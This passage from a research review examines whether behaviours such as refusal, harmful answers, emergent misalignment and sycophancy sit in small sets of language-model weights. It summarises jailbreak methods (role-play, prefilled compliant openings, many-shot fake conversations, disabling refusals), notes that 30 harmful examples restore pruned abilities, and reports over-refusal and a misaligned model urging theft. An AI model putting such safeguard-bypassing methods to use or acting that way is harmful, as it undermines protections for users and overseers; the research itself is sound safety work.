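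MLP neurons allow less of this, because SiLU acts on each of them separately and their outputs can't be mixed in the same way. But you can still double a neuron's up row and halve its down column without changing the model's output. The product of weight and gradient then stays the same for every weight involved, but other scores change. A plain gradient score halves for the up row and doubles for the down column, while Wanda's score doubles for the up row and stays the same for the down column. So even when two studies examine the same neuron in the same model, which of its projections looks more important can depend on the score they use.

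## The case that a small set of weights carries a behaviour

Researchers can test any mask, whichever score produced it, by changing the selected weights and seeing what the model does. The simplest interpretation of such tests is that some behaviours depend on a small set of weights that does little else. If so, the set should be sufficient for the behaviour, necessary for it and specific to it.

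### Installing a behaviour

The view that a small set of weights carries a behaviour goes back to grafting experiments that Panigrahi and colleagues published in 2023. They asked where a model stores the skills it gains from fine-tuning, and expected these skills to be spread widely, since fine-tuning can change every weight. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they trained a grafting mask that selected at most 0.01% of the weights.

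With 4,096 training examples per class, the grafted models kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned models' performance on every task. The average score fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on tasks that compare two sentences. With 64 examples per class, the share of performance kept fell to 93% or 94% on three tasks. These shares slightly overstate how much the grafts kept, because even guessing gets some answers right. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, the fine-tuned model scored 88.0% and the graft 84.7%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the graft kept 91% of the fine-tuned model's gain over guessing.

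The grafts' confidence was closer to their actual accuracy than the fine-tuned models' was, and the grafts performed better on unfamiliar data. After fine-tuning on QNLI, the full model scored 62.1% on SNLI, a related task with a different kind of sentence, while the graft scored 80.1%. Panigrahi and colleagues take this as a sign that the small set captures the core of the skill, and that many of the other changes only fit quirks of the training data. But the graft needs the rest of the pretrained model. When the researchers set the weights outside the mask to zero, even masks covering 90% of the model retained none of the skill.

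They also fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once and trained a separate mask for each. The masks overlapped very little, and slightly more for similar tasks. To see whether a graft for one task helps with another, they compared its gain on that task with the gain of the jointly trained model:

$$\text{relative gain} = \frac{P_{\text{graft}} - P_{\text{pretrained}}}{P_{\text{joint}} - P_{\text{pretrained}}}.$$

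If the pretrained model scores 50%, the jointly trained model 90% and the graft 78%, the relative gain is 0.7. Most grafts helped only with their own task and a few closely related ones. The grafts for two sentiment tasks each helped with the other task, as did those for two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. For two paraphrase tasks, only one of the grafts helped with the other task. When the researchers merged the masks of several tasks, the merged graft kept about 70% of the gain on those tasks and did little for unrelated ones, although each mask had been trained separately. You would expect this if fine-tuning had put each skill in its own part of the model.

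An overlap of a few percent could be called "very little overlap" but would still be far above chance, because two random masks that each cover 0.01% of a model would share only about one in 10,000 of their weights. Such small grafts also do not always exist. Masks for GPT-2 had to be five times as large, and after single-task training with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, no sparse graft performed well unless the training also penalised changes to the weights.

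A more recent experiment installs a behaviour in larger chat models. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, wanted models to refuse one category of harmful request, such as help with crime, without refusing harmless ones. They ran the model on harmful prompts followed by the beginning of either a refusal or a compliant answer, and used a refined form of attribution patching to find which columns of the down projections contribute most to the difference. They kept the top 15% to 20% of these columns, less than 5% of the model's weights. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model to refuse and another to comply, letting only the selected weights change, and added the difference between the copies to the original model:

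$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^{+} - \theta^{-}).$$

Here $\theta^{+}$ is the refusing copy, $\theta^{-}$ the complying one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refusals of crime-related requests rose from 42.2% to 83.6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%. When the researchers trained the down projections without a mask, the model refused 86.0% of the harmful requests but also 15.4% of the harmless ones, so restricting the change to the selected columns made it more specific to harmful requests. The masks for five categories of harm had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.57, compared with about 0.11 for random masks that each select a fifth of the columns.

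This mask is weaker evidence that a small set of weights carries refusal, because it covers a fifth of Llama's down-projection columns. That is about 376 million weights, thousands of times as many as Orgad and colleagues delete. Kasliwal and colleagues also tried the columns with the lowest attribution scores. In Llama, these produced a refusal rate on harmful requests about 20 percentage points lower than this mask did, averaged over the five categories. But in Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model from Google, the average difference was under 4 points, and on health questions the low-scoring columns produced more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Each setting was run only once. Training can apparently install refusal in weights that didn't carry it before, so installing it successfully doesn't show where the model's own refusals come from.

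### Removing harmful answers

Deletion avoids this problem because it can only disrupt what is already in the model. Orgad and colleagues pruned about 0.001% or less of the weights from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, three models trained to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses may still be able to write the harmful answer, so they tested the models with eight kinds of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past refusals by changing either the prompt or the model itself.

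The main test requests came from a separate dataset, HEx-PHI, and covered adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and violations of privacy. A classifier scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or a harmless answer, to 1, for full and useful compliance. An answer that agreed to help but gave no specifics got a low score.

Pruning sharply lowered the scores under most attacks. When an attack translated the requests and added a role-play instruction, the unpruned models averaged 0.24, 0.15 and 0.34, while the pruned ones averaged 0.002 or less. Pruning had less effect against the strongest attack, which disables the model's refusals and also supplies the opening words of a compliant answer. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. For comparison, the larger Qwen model scores 0.66 without pruning when the researchers only disable its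 refusals.

Llama also remained vulnerable to long prompts full of invented conversations in which an assistant complies. With 16 such conversations, the pruned model scored 0.25 and the unpruned model 0.22. Two of the three models therefore kept a good part of the ability, so the small set of weights seems to carry much of the behaviour but not all of it.

Pruned models that could still refuse often went back to refusing even after the attacker had supplied a compliant opening. When the researchers had disabled refusal, the models often wrote incoherent text, such as a single letter repeated. The incoherence matters more for the argument, because extra caution can't explain it.

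Most other abilities declined only slightly. Average accuracy on a group of reasoning benchmarks fell from 0.63 to 0.58 in Llama and from 0.66 to 0.62 in the smaller Qwen model. Trivia accuracy, which was used to choose how much to prune, fell by about four points in both models. Instruction following declined most, partly because the pruned models refused too often.

Pruning did much more damage in a closer test of harmless requests. Orgad and colleagues wrote harmless questions about personal finance, a subject in which models also learn to refuse some requests, such as help with insider trading. Llama refused 2.3% of these questions before pruning and 70.1% after. The Qwen models still answered most of them, but opened 73% and 46% of their replies with an apology, which they had never done before pruning. The researchers say their account predicts this, because the pruned weights are closely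 tied to subjects the model has learned to refuse. But the result also means that the pruned weights aren't specific to harmful answers, at least in Llama. General benchmarks didn't show the damage because they contain few questions close to the border of what the model refuses.

### Checking that the selection matters

When Orgad and colleagues instead pruned a control set of random weights, neither the harmfulness scores nor the benchmark results changed, so the effect depends on which weights they prune. This test is easy to pass, since most individual weights in a large model have little effect.

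In a stricter test, the researchers left the selected weights intact and pruned the same number of weights ranked just below them. This reduced harmful answers, but by less than pruning the top weights. The difference was large in the Qwen models, especially under the strongest attack, but modest in Llama, where pruning the lower-ranked weights also did more damage to instruction following. If the behaviour depended on a sharply bounded set of weights, pruning the next ones in the ranking should have had very little effect. In Llama, at least, importance seems to decline gradually, and the size of the mask is partly the researchers' choice.

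Orgad and colleagues also tried to remove factual knowledge with the method, using 1,000 trivia questions to score the weights. In all three models, the ability to give harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy, so the method doesn't make every ability look separable. But factual recall is much broader than answering harmful requests, and a useful harmful answer needs facts, so some of the joint decline would happen however the model's weights were arranged. A second narrow behaviour would have been a fairer control.

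Orgad and colleagues also found that the weights important for refusal sit close together. Pruning only the selected weights in five to seven consecutive blocks removed refusal as effectively as pruning them throughout the model. For harmful answers, pruning had to cover a range of 16 of Llama's 32 blocks, and in the Qwen models no range covering half the blocks or fewer was enough. The few weights behind harmful answers are therefore spread through much of the model's depth. The researchers argue that this counts against the idea that pruning cuts a single step on a longer path, because a single step should have shown up within a short range of blocks.

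They still claim only that the pruned weights are necessary, and say the full mechanism must also include general language abilities used in many other tasks.

### Different harms, shared weights

A model could have separate mechanisms for writing malware, hate speech and other harmful content, or it could use some of the same weights for all of them. To find out, Orgad and colleagues computed masks from one category of harm and tested the pruned models on another. They removed examples that belonged to both categories, such as a request for malware that steals personal data when the test category was privacy violation.

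Pruning the weights for one category of harm substantially reduced harmful answers in almost every other category. Pruning the malware weights, for example, also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The weights selected for different harmful categories also overlapped, but had almost no overlap with those selected for trivia questions. The low overlap with trivia is partly due to the method, which spares weights that matter for ordinary text. The transfer between categories is stronger evidence because it is a change in the model's behaviour.

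This result suggests that the weights perform a function that many kinds of harmful answer need. Separate memorised answers for each subject would not easily explain the result. The function is still unclear, but it might involve harmfulness itself or something more ordinary, such as continuing to comply on a subject where the model has learned to stop.

### Writing harmful text and recognising it

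Orgad and colleagues also tested whether pruning had removed the models' understanding of harm along with their ability to produce harmful text. They asked Llama and the smaller Qwen model to say whether a request was harmful and to explain why. The pruned models refused nearly every request for an explanation, so the researchers supplied the opening words of each reply.

| | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
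|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

Both models could still recognise harmful requests and give reasonable explanations after they had almost stopped producing harmful answers. The separation was only partial, because the explanations became worse and Llama called almost a third of harmless requests harmful. But the models lost much more of their ability to write harmful answers than of their ability to understand them.

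Pruning could impair either refusal or the ability to give harmful answers without impairing the other. Pruning the weights that suppress harmful answers made the models refuse much less and raised their harmfulness scores to 0.73 and 0.78, while pruning the weights that support such answers left refusal working. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation and treat it as better evidence than a one-way result, because it rules out one ability just being more fragile.

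Explaining harm and giving harmful answers didn't separate as neatly in Llama. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights that help the model explain why a request is harmful, its harmful answers also nearly disappeared, with a score of 0.03, and much of its writing on harmful subjects became incoherent. Its trivia accuracy hardly changed. They found a set of weights in Qwen whose removal stopped it recognising harm without wrecking its general abilities, but found none in Llama. The four masks for writing, refusing, explaining and recognising had Jaccard overlaps below 0.033, so in Llama even masks that shared few weights could damage the same ability.

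Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples brought back much of what pruning had removed, and the pruned models again produced answers that the classifier rated as harmful. A second judge rated how useful the answers would be to someone with bad intentions, and it scored the pruned models lower than the unpruned ones. Some answers had the format and vocabulary of real instructions but contained nothing anyone could use. Orgad and colleagues conclude that pruning disrupts how the models produce harmful answers but leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place.

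The return of harmful behaviour after training on thirty examples fits the view that the small set of weights has a particular function, but it also limits how much the set can contain. Thirty examples can't teach a model chemistry or programming, so most of what goes into a harmful answer must already have been in the remaining weights. The behaviour could have returned because training gave the deleted weights new values or because other weights took over their function, and the harmfulness scores can't distinguish these explanations.

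### Before and after alignment training

Orgad and colleagues found that small masks do not work equally well in all models of similar size, which is evidence that the masks are not an artefact of the method. For each model, they varied how many weights they pruned and recorded how far harmfulness fell for a given loss of trivia accuracy. When they allowed a loss of up to five points and supplied a compliant opening, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but by only 48% in the pretrained model it was built from.

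They also followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through its training. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness they found at each stage without losing more than ten points of trivia accuracy.

| Stage of training | Compliant opening supplied | Refusals also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 55% | not tested |
| Long-context training | 78% | not tested |
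| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer the better of two answers. After supervised fine-tuning, pruning seems to work mainly by making the model refuse more, since disabling refusals halves the effect. After DPO, disabling refusals makes little difference, so pruning must also be damaging the model's ability to write the answer. Orgad and colleagues suggest that training first teaches the model to refuse, and that further optimisation then concentrates the harmful ability in a smaller and more separable set of weights.

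The ten-point limit behind these percentages is a little lenient, because OLMo's trivia accuracy was only 0.33 to 0.45 to begin with, and a loss of ten points is more than a fifth of that. With a five-point limit, the reductions with refusals disabled were 39%, 83% and 73% for the last three stages, still with a large jump at DPO. Each checkpoint has also had more training than the one before it, so the sequence can't show that DPO itself caused the jump. The researchers say that showing this would take a controlled experiment.

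Other models broadly fit the pattern. Pretrained Qwen models allowed nearly as clean a separation as the aligned ones, but they already refused many requests, which suggests that their training data included examples of refusal. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, showed a reduction of only 12% with refusals disabled and a five-point limit. Larger Qwen models also separated better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no useful separation, the 7-billion one did but lost significant trivia accuracy, and the two larger models separated best.

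The differences between models strengthen the case that the small sets reflect something real about the networks. They also suggest that only some trained models have a compact set of weights for harmful answers, so one should not be expected for every behaviour or at every model size.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on bad answers in one narrow area can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, a failure that Jan Betley and others named emergent misalignment in 2025. For example, a model that Orgad and colleagues trained on bad medical advice suggested that a woman tired of her husband should steal from him.

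To test whether this spread also depends on a small set of weights, they used three datasets of bad advice, about medicine, extreme sports and finance. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples from one dataset and collected its answers to another 1,000 questions. They used those answers to choose which weights to prune from the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on bad advice, and then fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data.

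For all three models and all three datasets, the pruned models learned to give the narrow bad advice just as well as the unpruned ones, but misbehaved less on other subjects. Pruning the weights chosen from one dataset usually also reduced this wider misbehaviour after training on another. Pruning random weights didn't reduce it, and pruning the weights that matter for complying with harmful requests reduced it only occasionally and by less. So the weights for complying are mostly different from the ones through which bad advice spreads to other subjects.

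This experiment comes closer than the others to separating two behaviours that look almost the same from outside. Both involve giving bad answers, and the same training produces both, but pruning affected one far more than the other. Pruning usually did little damage to other abilities, although the smaller Qwen model lost a significant part of its coding ability when the researchers used the extreme-sports data. Because they pruned the weights before any bad training, the mechanism that spreads its effects must already partly exist in the model.

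### A stable location for sycophancy

A last case concerns sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer to match what the user believes. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, studied it in three mixture-of-experts models, in which many small MLPs, called experts, replace a single one in each block. For each token, a router picks a few of the experts to use. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a stated opinion and measured the "belief push",

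$$\Delta = s(\text{with opinion}) - s(\text{without opinion}),$$

where $s$ is the model's score for the option that agrees with the user minus its score for the other option. If the agreeing option leads by 2 when the user states an opinion and trails by 1 otherwise, the belief push is 3. A model that would have agreed anyway has a push of zero, so simple agreement doesn't count as sycophancy.

They then swapped activations between the two versions of a question. They selected a component if removing the opinion from its activation reduced the push and adding the opinion created it, with both effects larger than for a comparable component. This identified eight attention heads and five experts in OLMoE, ten heads and no experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, and 13 heads and six experts in Granite, along with several whole attention and expert layers. The selected components therefore passed tests of both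 necessity and sufficiency, at least for their activations.

Hassani and colleagues left the models' weights unchanged and trained a mask that sets how strongly to subtract the "opinion" direction from each component's output, depending on that component's activation. They trained the mask three times per model, with different data samples and starting values, and it acted on the same components each time. It removed 90% of the belief push in OLMoE, 63% in Qwen and 32% in Granite. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell to between 82% and 89% of their original level, so the mask's effect wasn't very specific.

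The edit also applied only at the token where the model chooses its answer, so it is unclear whether it would work in ordinary conversation. Because the result was stable, the location is probably not an accident of one training run. But in Granite the mask selected the same components every time and still left two-thirds of the belief push in place, so a reproducible location may not account for most of a behaviour.

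## The case that small knockouts reveal bottlenecks

Deletion experiments alone can't distinguish weights that perform most of the computation behind a behaviour from weights that the computation only has to pass through. A blown fuse stops an oven, though the fuse doesn't heat the food. On the bottleneck reading, many localisation results have found weights of the second kind. A small change that destroys the behaviour shows where the model is fragile, but the behaviour itself depends on computation in much of the network.

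### One weight that breaks a whole model

The most extreme knockout removes a single weight from Llama-7B and leaves the model unable to write coherent text (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*). Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, which is close to chance. Perplexity, roughly the number of tokens among which the model's prediction is split at each step, rose from 5.7 to 1,211 on Wikipedia text. Deleting the 7,000 other largest weights instead, some of them larger than this "super weight", left accuracy at 69.2%.

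Llama-7B surely doesn't keep its grammar and general knowledge in one number, its super weight. This weight is in the down projection of an early MLP, where it multiplies one neuron's unusually large activation and writes a huge value into a single entry of the residual stream. Later blocks only add to the stream, so the value stays there until the end. It has the same size and token position whatever the prompt is, so it carries no information about the prompt. The later layers have presumably come to rely on it as a constant.

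Without the super weight, the model tends to predict very common words and punctuation. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues also deleted the weight but restored the large constant value to the stream. This recovered 42% of the lost accuracy, bringing it to about 50%, so the loss of that value explains less than half of the damage.

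An informal experiment on OLMo-1B, a small open model, suggests that other weights can do most of what a super weight does. Deleting one of the model's super weights raised perplexity from 17.4 to 2,884. The experimenter then froze the damaged model and trained a correction to one row of the same down projection, using the intact model's outputs as the target. That row contains the weights through which all the block's neurons write to the entry of the stream that had lost its large value. After 400 steps, perplexity had fallen to 25.2, which reversed 93% of the increase in loss. The correction was spread over many neurons rather than simply restoring the deleted weight, and keeping only its 16 largest entries made the model clearly worse.

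The repair used the same block and the same entry of the stream, so it doesn't show that any part of the network could have done the same. But it fits a pattern in Yu and colleagues' list of super weights. Five of the models they list have more than one, and in four of these (all but Phi-3-mini) each model's super weights share a row number, so they all write to the same entry. The model seems to depend on a large value in the right place, and which neuron supplies it matters less.

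Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the damage in five models. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 text samples they tried, so these weights are a fixed feature of the model. To test whether important weights are also good ones to train, they trained only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights in OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy, a science quiz. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random positions in the down projections instead raised accuracy to 64.2%.

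This second result is less about super weights than the paper's title suggests. Yu and colleagues found at most six per model, so nearly all of the trained weights were large but not super weights. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues found that deleting weights chosen by size had no measurable effect. Still, if an ability were stored in the weights whose deletion damages it, training those weights should have worked at least as well as training weights at random positions.

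### Single and double dissociation

A super weight is easy to recognise as a bottleneck because removing it breaks everything. Narrower damage is harder to interpret. When an injury impairs a patient's reading but not their recognition of faces, this single dissociation might only mean that reading is more demanding. If both abilities draw on one resource, and reading needs 80% of it but recognising faces only 40%, an injury that leaves 60% will impair only reading.

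No amount of damage to that resource could produce a second patient who reads well but can't recognise faces. The two patients would form a double dissociation, like the one Orgad and colleagues found between refusal and harmful answers.

A double dissociation shows that two abilities don't depend on the same parts in the same way, but not that either part specialises in its ability. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a machine whose design is completely known. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. After each removal, they checked whether the chip could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

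Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three, and removing any one of the other 385 stopped one or two. The chip is older than all three games, and none of its transistors is specific to a game. They carry out simple operations such as addition, so removing one stops only the games that need its operation to start. If one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and another stops only Space Invaders, the pair makes a textbook double dissociation even though neither is specific to the game it stops. Jonas and Kording call the apparent specificity "grossly misleading" and don't expect it to hold for other games.

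The error comes from testing too few behaviours. In a test of three games, a transistor looks specific to one game if the other two happen not to use it. Many of these transistors would probably stop looking specific if the test covered a thousand games. The weights that Orgad and colleagues pruned in Llama likewise looked fairly specific until the test with harmless finance questions.

The chip has modules, including registers that hold numbers and a unit that does arithmetic, so it isn't an argument against them. Removing single transistors and sorting them by the game they affected failed to reveal these modules because no game corresponds to one. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from the removals if the processor had been repeating a single operation.

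In the parable *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects computers that someone has hit with a hammer, picks the few with faulty displays, and finds that they share damage to the video card. She correctly attributes the picture to the video card, although she still doesn't know how the card produces it. But cutting the card's power cable would have caused the same symptom.

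### Telling a source from a relay

A restoration test can distinguish a part that produces an output from one that only transmits it. Adding a working video card to a computer that lacks one should give it a picture, but adding a cable shouldn't. Weight patching applies the same idea to language models by copying the weights of single components from an instruction-tuned model into its base model.

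Sun and colleagues compared weight patching with activation patching on instructions to answer in English capitals, mainly in Llama-3.2-3B. Activation patching mostly selected attention heads in the middle layers, and weight patching mostly selected neurons in the early ones. Disabling a few of the heads made the model much worse at following the instruction, but restoring only those heads in the base model brought back little of the ability. Disabling the early neurons did more damage than disabling the heads, and restoring them recovered substantially more of the ability.

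Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons produce a signal which the heads then gather and route. As further evidence, the important heads attend much more to the words of the instruction than the same heads do in the base model. The researchers also traced backwards from the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest to find the neurons that supply them, and found many of the neurons that weight patching had already picked out. Averaged over six types of instruction, the overlap was 54% for the best-matching head and 35% across all 20.

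These heads fit the bottleneck reading, which predicts a small set of components that a behaviour needs but that can't produce it. A study that only deleted components would have found both these heads and the neurons, but couldn't have distinguished the two groups. However, the head patches leave out the key and value weights, and this omission could explain some of the missing recovery.

The early neurons also have a collective threshold. No single neuron accounts for the behaviour, but disabling a fairly small group can make it collapse abruptly. So the size of the smallest group whose removal destroys the behaviour partly measures how close the model is to the threshold, rather than how many neurons contribute. Neurons in the later layers have more additive effects.

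In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the components that make a model refuse once it has detected a sensitive subject. In Qwen3-8B, the best candidate was one attention head in layer 17, which he calls a gate in the behavioural sense. The head attends mainly to the sensitive word in politically sensitive prompts, but it attends to punctuation in harmless prompts with the same sentence structure.

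Frank tested ten candidate heads by swapping their activations between sensitive prompts and matched harmless ones. He measured the gap between the two prompts in how likely the model was to give an ordinary answer. Giving the sensitive prompt one head's harmless activation closed 1.1% of the gap, and the reverse swap moved the harmless prompt 0.3% of the way towards refusal. Both effects were small, but their product was about 70 times what chance would give. Across 120 pairs of prompts, disabling the head also reduced how much five of six later heads contributed directly to refusal. Disabling the corresponding head had the same effect on three of five later heads in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B.

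The head would have been easy to miss because it ranked only 292nd of 1,152 heads by direct contribution to the output. It acts mainly through later heads. But it doesn't determine the response. In Frank's test of Phi-4-mini, human judges counted 33 refusals in 33 written answers before he disabled that model's gate head and 32 in 33 afterwards. With so few answers, the true change could be anything from 15 percentage points fewer refusals to 8 more.

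Removing a strict bottleneck would have stopped the refusals, so this head isn't one, at least in Phi-4-mini. The result supports the weaker claim that a component can influence many later ones without containing the behaviour. It is also a reason for caution about internal measurements, because the head had effects in both directions inside the model, as a necessary and sufficient component should, but people reading the answers would hardly have noticed its removal.

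### Changing the behaviour from somewhere else

If a behaviour sits in one place, changing the weights there should alter it more effectively than changing weights elsewhere. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The paper located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The experimenter then copies activations from the clean run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, to find which layers restore the probability of "Seattle".

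The researchers then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to one down projection. Across 652 facts, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edit worked. Adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to change.

On average, ROME achieved over 96% of the largest possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, which limits what we can conclude from the 94.7%. Much of the explained variation may come from the difference between the last layer and the rest, leaving little for tracing to predict. An edit might also work by writing the new answer strongly enough to outweigh the old one, wherever the old one is stored. Hase and colleagues also tried an editing task closer to what tracing measures, in which the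 edit had to bring out the true answer despite the noise. Tracing did help to predict success on this task, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, showed that fine-tuning hardly needs a well-chosen location. They trained only a random selection of weights from the query and value projections and compared the result with training the whole model. The table gives the average scores on 11 language tasks for three sizes of OPT, a family of open models.

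| Share of weights trained | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62.4 | 70.2 | 75.8 |
| 0.1% | 62.1 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| 0.01% | 60.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 |
| 0.001% | 57.0 | 66.7 | 75.2 |

0.001% is about 130,000 weights in the largest model but only about 1,250 in the smallest, which may be why the smallest model loses more. Earlier researchers had treated random masks as a weak baseline. Xu and Zhang found that a model trained with random masks learns too little unless the training steps are unusually large.

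This makes the success of Panigrahi and colleagues' small grafts less surprising. OPT-125M is similar in size to their RoBERTa-base, and training a random 0.01% of it, the upper limit for their masks, gives 97% of the full score, though on different tasks. So a mask that small can be enough for a task even if there is nothing special about the weights in it. However, Xu and Zhang trained the chosen weights to new values, while a graft has to use the values that ordinary fine-tuning produced. Random masks show that a skill could be put almost anywhere, but ordinary fine-tuning may still have put it in one place.

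Later work found the same problem with edits to attention heads. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, revisited a method that makes Alpaca-7B more truthful by shifting the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 heads. The method picks the heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones. With the method's own edits, editing these 16 heads worked clearly better than editing random sets of 16. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set, editing the same random heads often worked as well as editing the chosen ones. They also tried 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone was enough.

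The original comparison had favoured the chosen heads because the method computed its edits from the same activations it used to choose them. If a head's activations contain little information about truth, such an edit is mostly noise. The value of a random control therefore depends on how well the experimenter edits the random location. If that edit is poor, almost any chosen location will look special by comparison.

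Size can mislead in a similar way. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) audits two medical models, MedGemma-4B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, by comparing each with the general model its developers started from. It adds parts of the weight difference to the general model and measures how much of the gain on 1,810 medical exam questions returns. For MedGemma, all the changes to the attention and MLP matrices together restored 97% of the gain, and the MLP changes alone restored 70%.

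Whether the medical skill appears to be concentrated in the MLPs depends on how the control is matched for size. Random subsets of the changes with the same number of parameters restored 81% on average, which makes the MLPs look ordinary. They look special when the researchers instead match the subsets to the total squared size of the MLP changes, because those subsets restored only 56% on average.

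For HuatuoGPT, the MLP changes restored 102% of the gain, and the two kinds of control restored 112% and 110%. These controls are weaker than they look because MLPs hold 87% of the parameters in question, so any subset of equal size must contain at least 85% of the MLP weights. Removing the attention changes from the full update should leave exactly the MLP changes, so the two tests should give the same result. They do for MedGemma, at 70%. For HuatuoGPT, however, the paper reports 76% when the attention changes are removed and 102% when only the MLP changes are applied, so the tests may have started from slightly different models.

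The audit covers whole families of matrices, so it can't support conclusions about 0.0005% of a model. But it shows why a claim that part of a model is sufficient needs a control of the same size, and why one control may not be enough.

### What the controls rule out

The crudest bottleneck reading is that removing a small set of weights destroys a behaviour because the set contains something the whole model needs, such as a super weight. Orgad and colleagues' benchmark tests and random-weight control rule this out for harmful answers. Their method also spares weights that matter for ordinary text, so it should not remove super weights.

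The findings on random masks and random heads don't apply to deletion either, because deleting weights can't create a behaviour in a new place. If deleting one set of weights stops a behaviour and deleting a comparable random set doesn't, the behaviour depended on something in the first set.

Weight patching provides some evidence for sources too. Sun and colleagues restored the 2,000 early neurons they had located for one type of instruction and tested all six types. Recovery was usually strongest for the type the neurons had been located for, and partial for others. Restoring a general-purpose bottleneck should have helped with all six about equally. But 2,000 neurons contain millions of weights, so this source is far larger than the smallest sets that can break a behaviour.

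A narrower version of the bottleneck interpretation is consistent with all of these controls. The critical weights could serve only one behaviour yet perform little of the computation behind it, like a switch wired to a single lamp. Deleting them would disable only that behaviour, random deletions would have no effect, and the rest of the machinery that produces the behaviour would stay intact. That would explain why 30 training examples restored so much of the harmful behaviour in Orgad and colleagues' pruned models, but so would a compact set of weights that does perform the computation and is quick to relearn.

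How well a change resists attack might help to show whether it removed a behaviour's source or only a relay. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) hypothesises that edits to a fact last better in the layers where the model looks the fact up than in the later layers that extract the answer. If an edit to the later layers leaves the knowledge in the residual stream, an attacker may find another way to extract it. By the same logic, a behaviour should be easier to restore after removing a relay than after removing its source.

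All of these tests are limited because nobody knows the true location of a behaviour in an ordinary model. Checking one attribution method against another only measures whether they agree. Jonas and Kording recommended trying methods on systems whose workings are already known, and *LACUNA* (2026) does something similar for language models. It fixes which weights will store a piece of knowledge before the model is trained on the data, then compares the weights that a method picks with the real ones. A method that fails this test deserves little trust on other models. Success shows that a method can find a compact location that was planted, but ordinary training may not produce one.

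## The case that modules cut across heads and matrices

Nearly all the experiments so far divide a model into single weights, neurons, heads or whole matrices, which are units its architecture supplies. If the model has modules, they needn't follow these divisions, just as the modules of the chip in Jonas and Kording's study didn't follow its transistors. Individual weights in a head's value matrix are an especially doubtful unit, because rotating the head's channels changes these weights but not what the head computes.

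### One mechanism in four weights

An alternative unit is the rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector $u$ and a row vector $v^\top$. The entry in row $i$ and column $k$ is $u_i v_k$. Multiplying this matrix by an input $x$ gives $(v \cdot x)\,u$. In other words, the matrix reads how much of the direction $v$ the input contains and writes that much of the direction $u$. For example, this matrix is the sum of two such parts:

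$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

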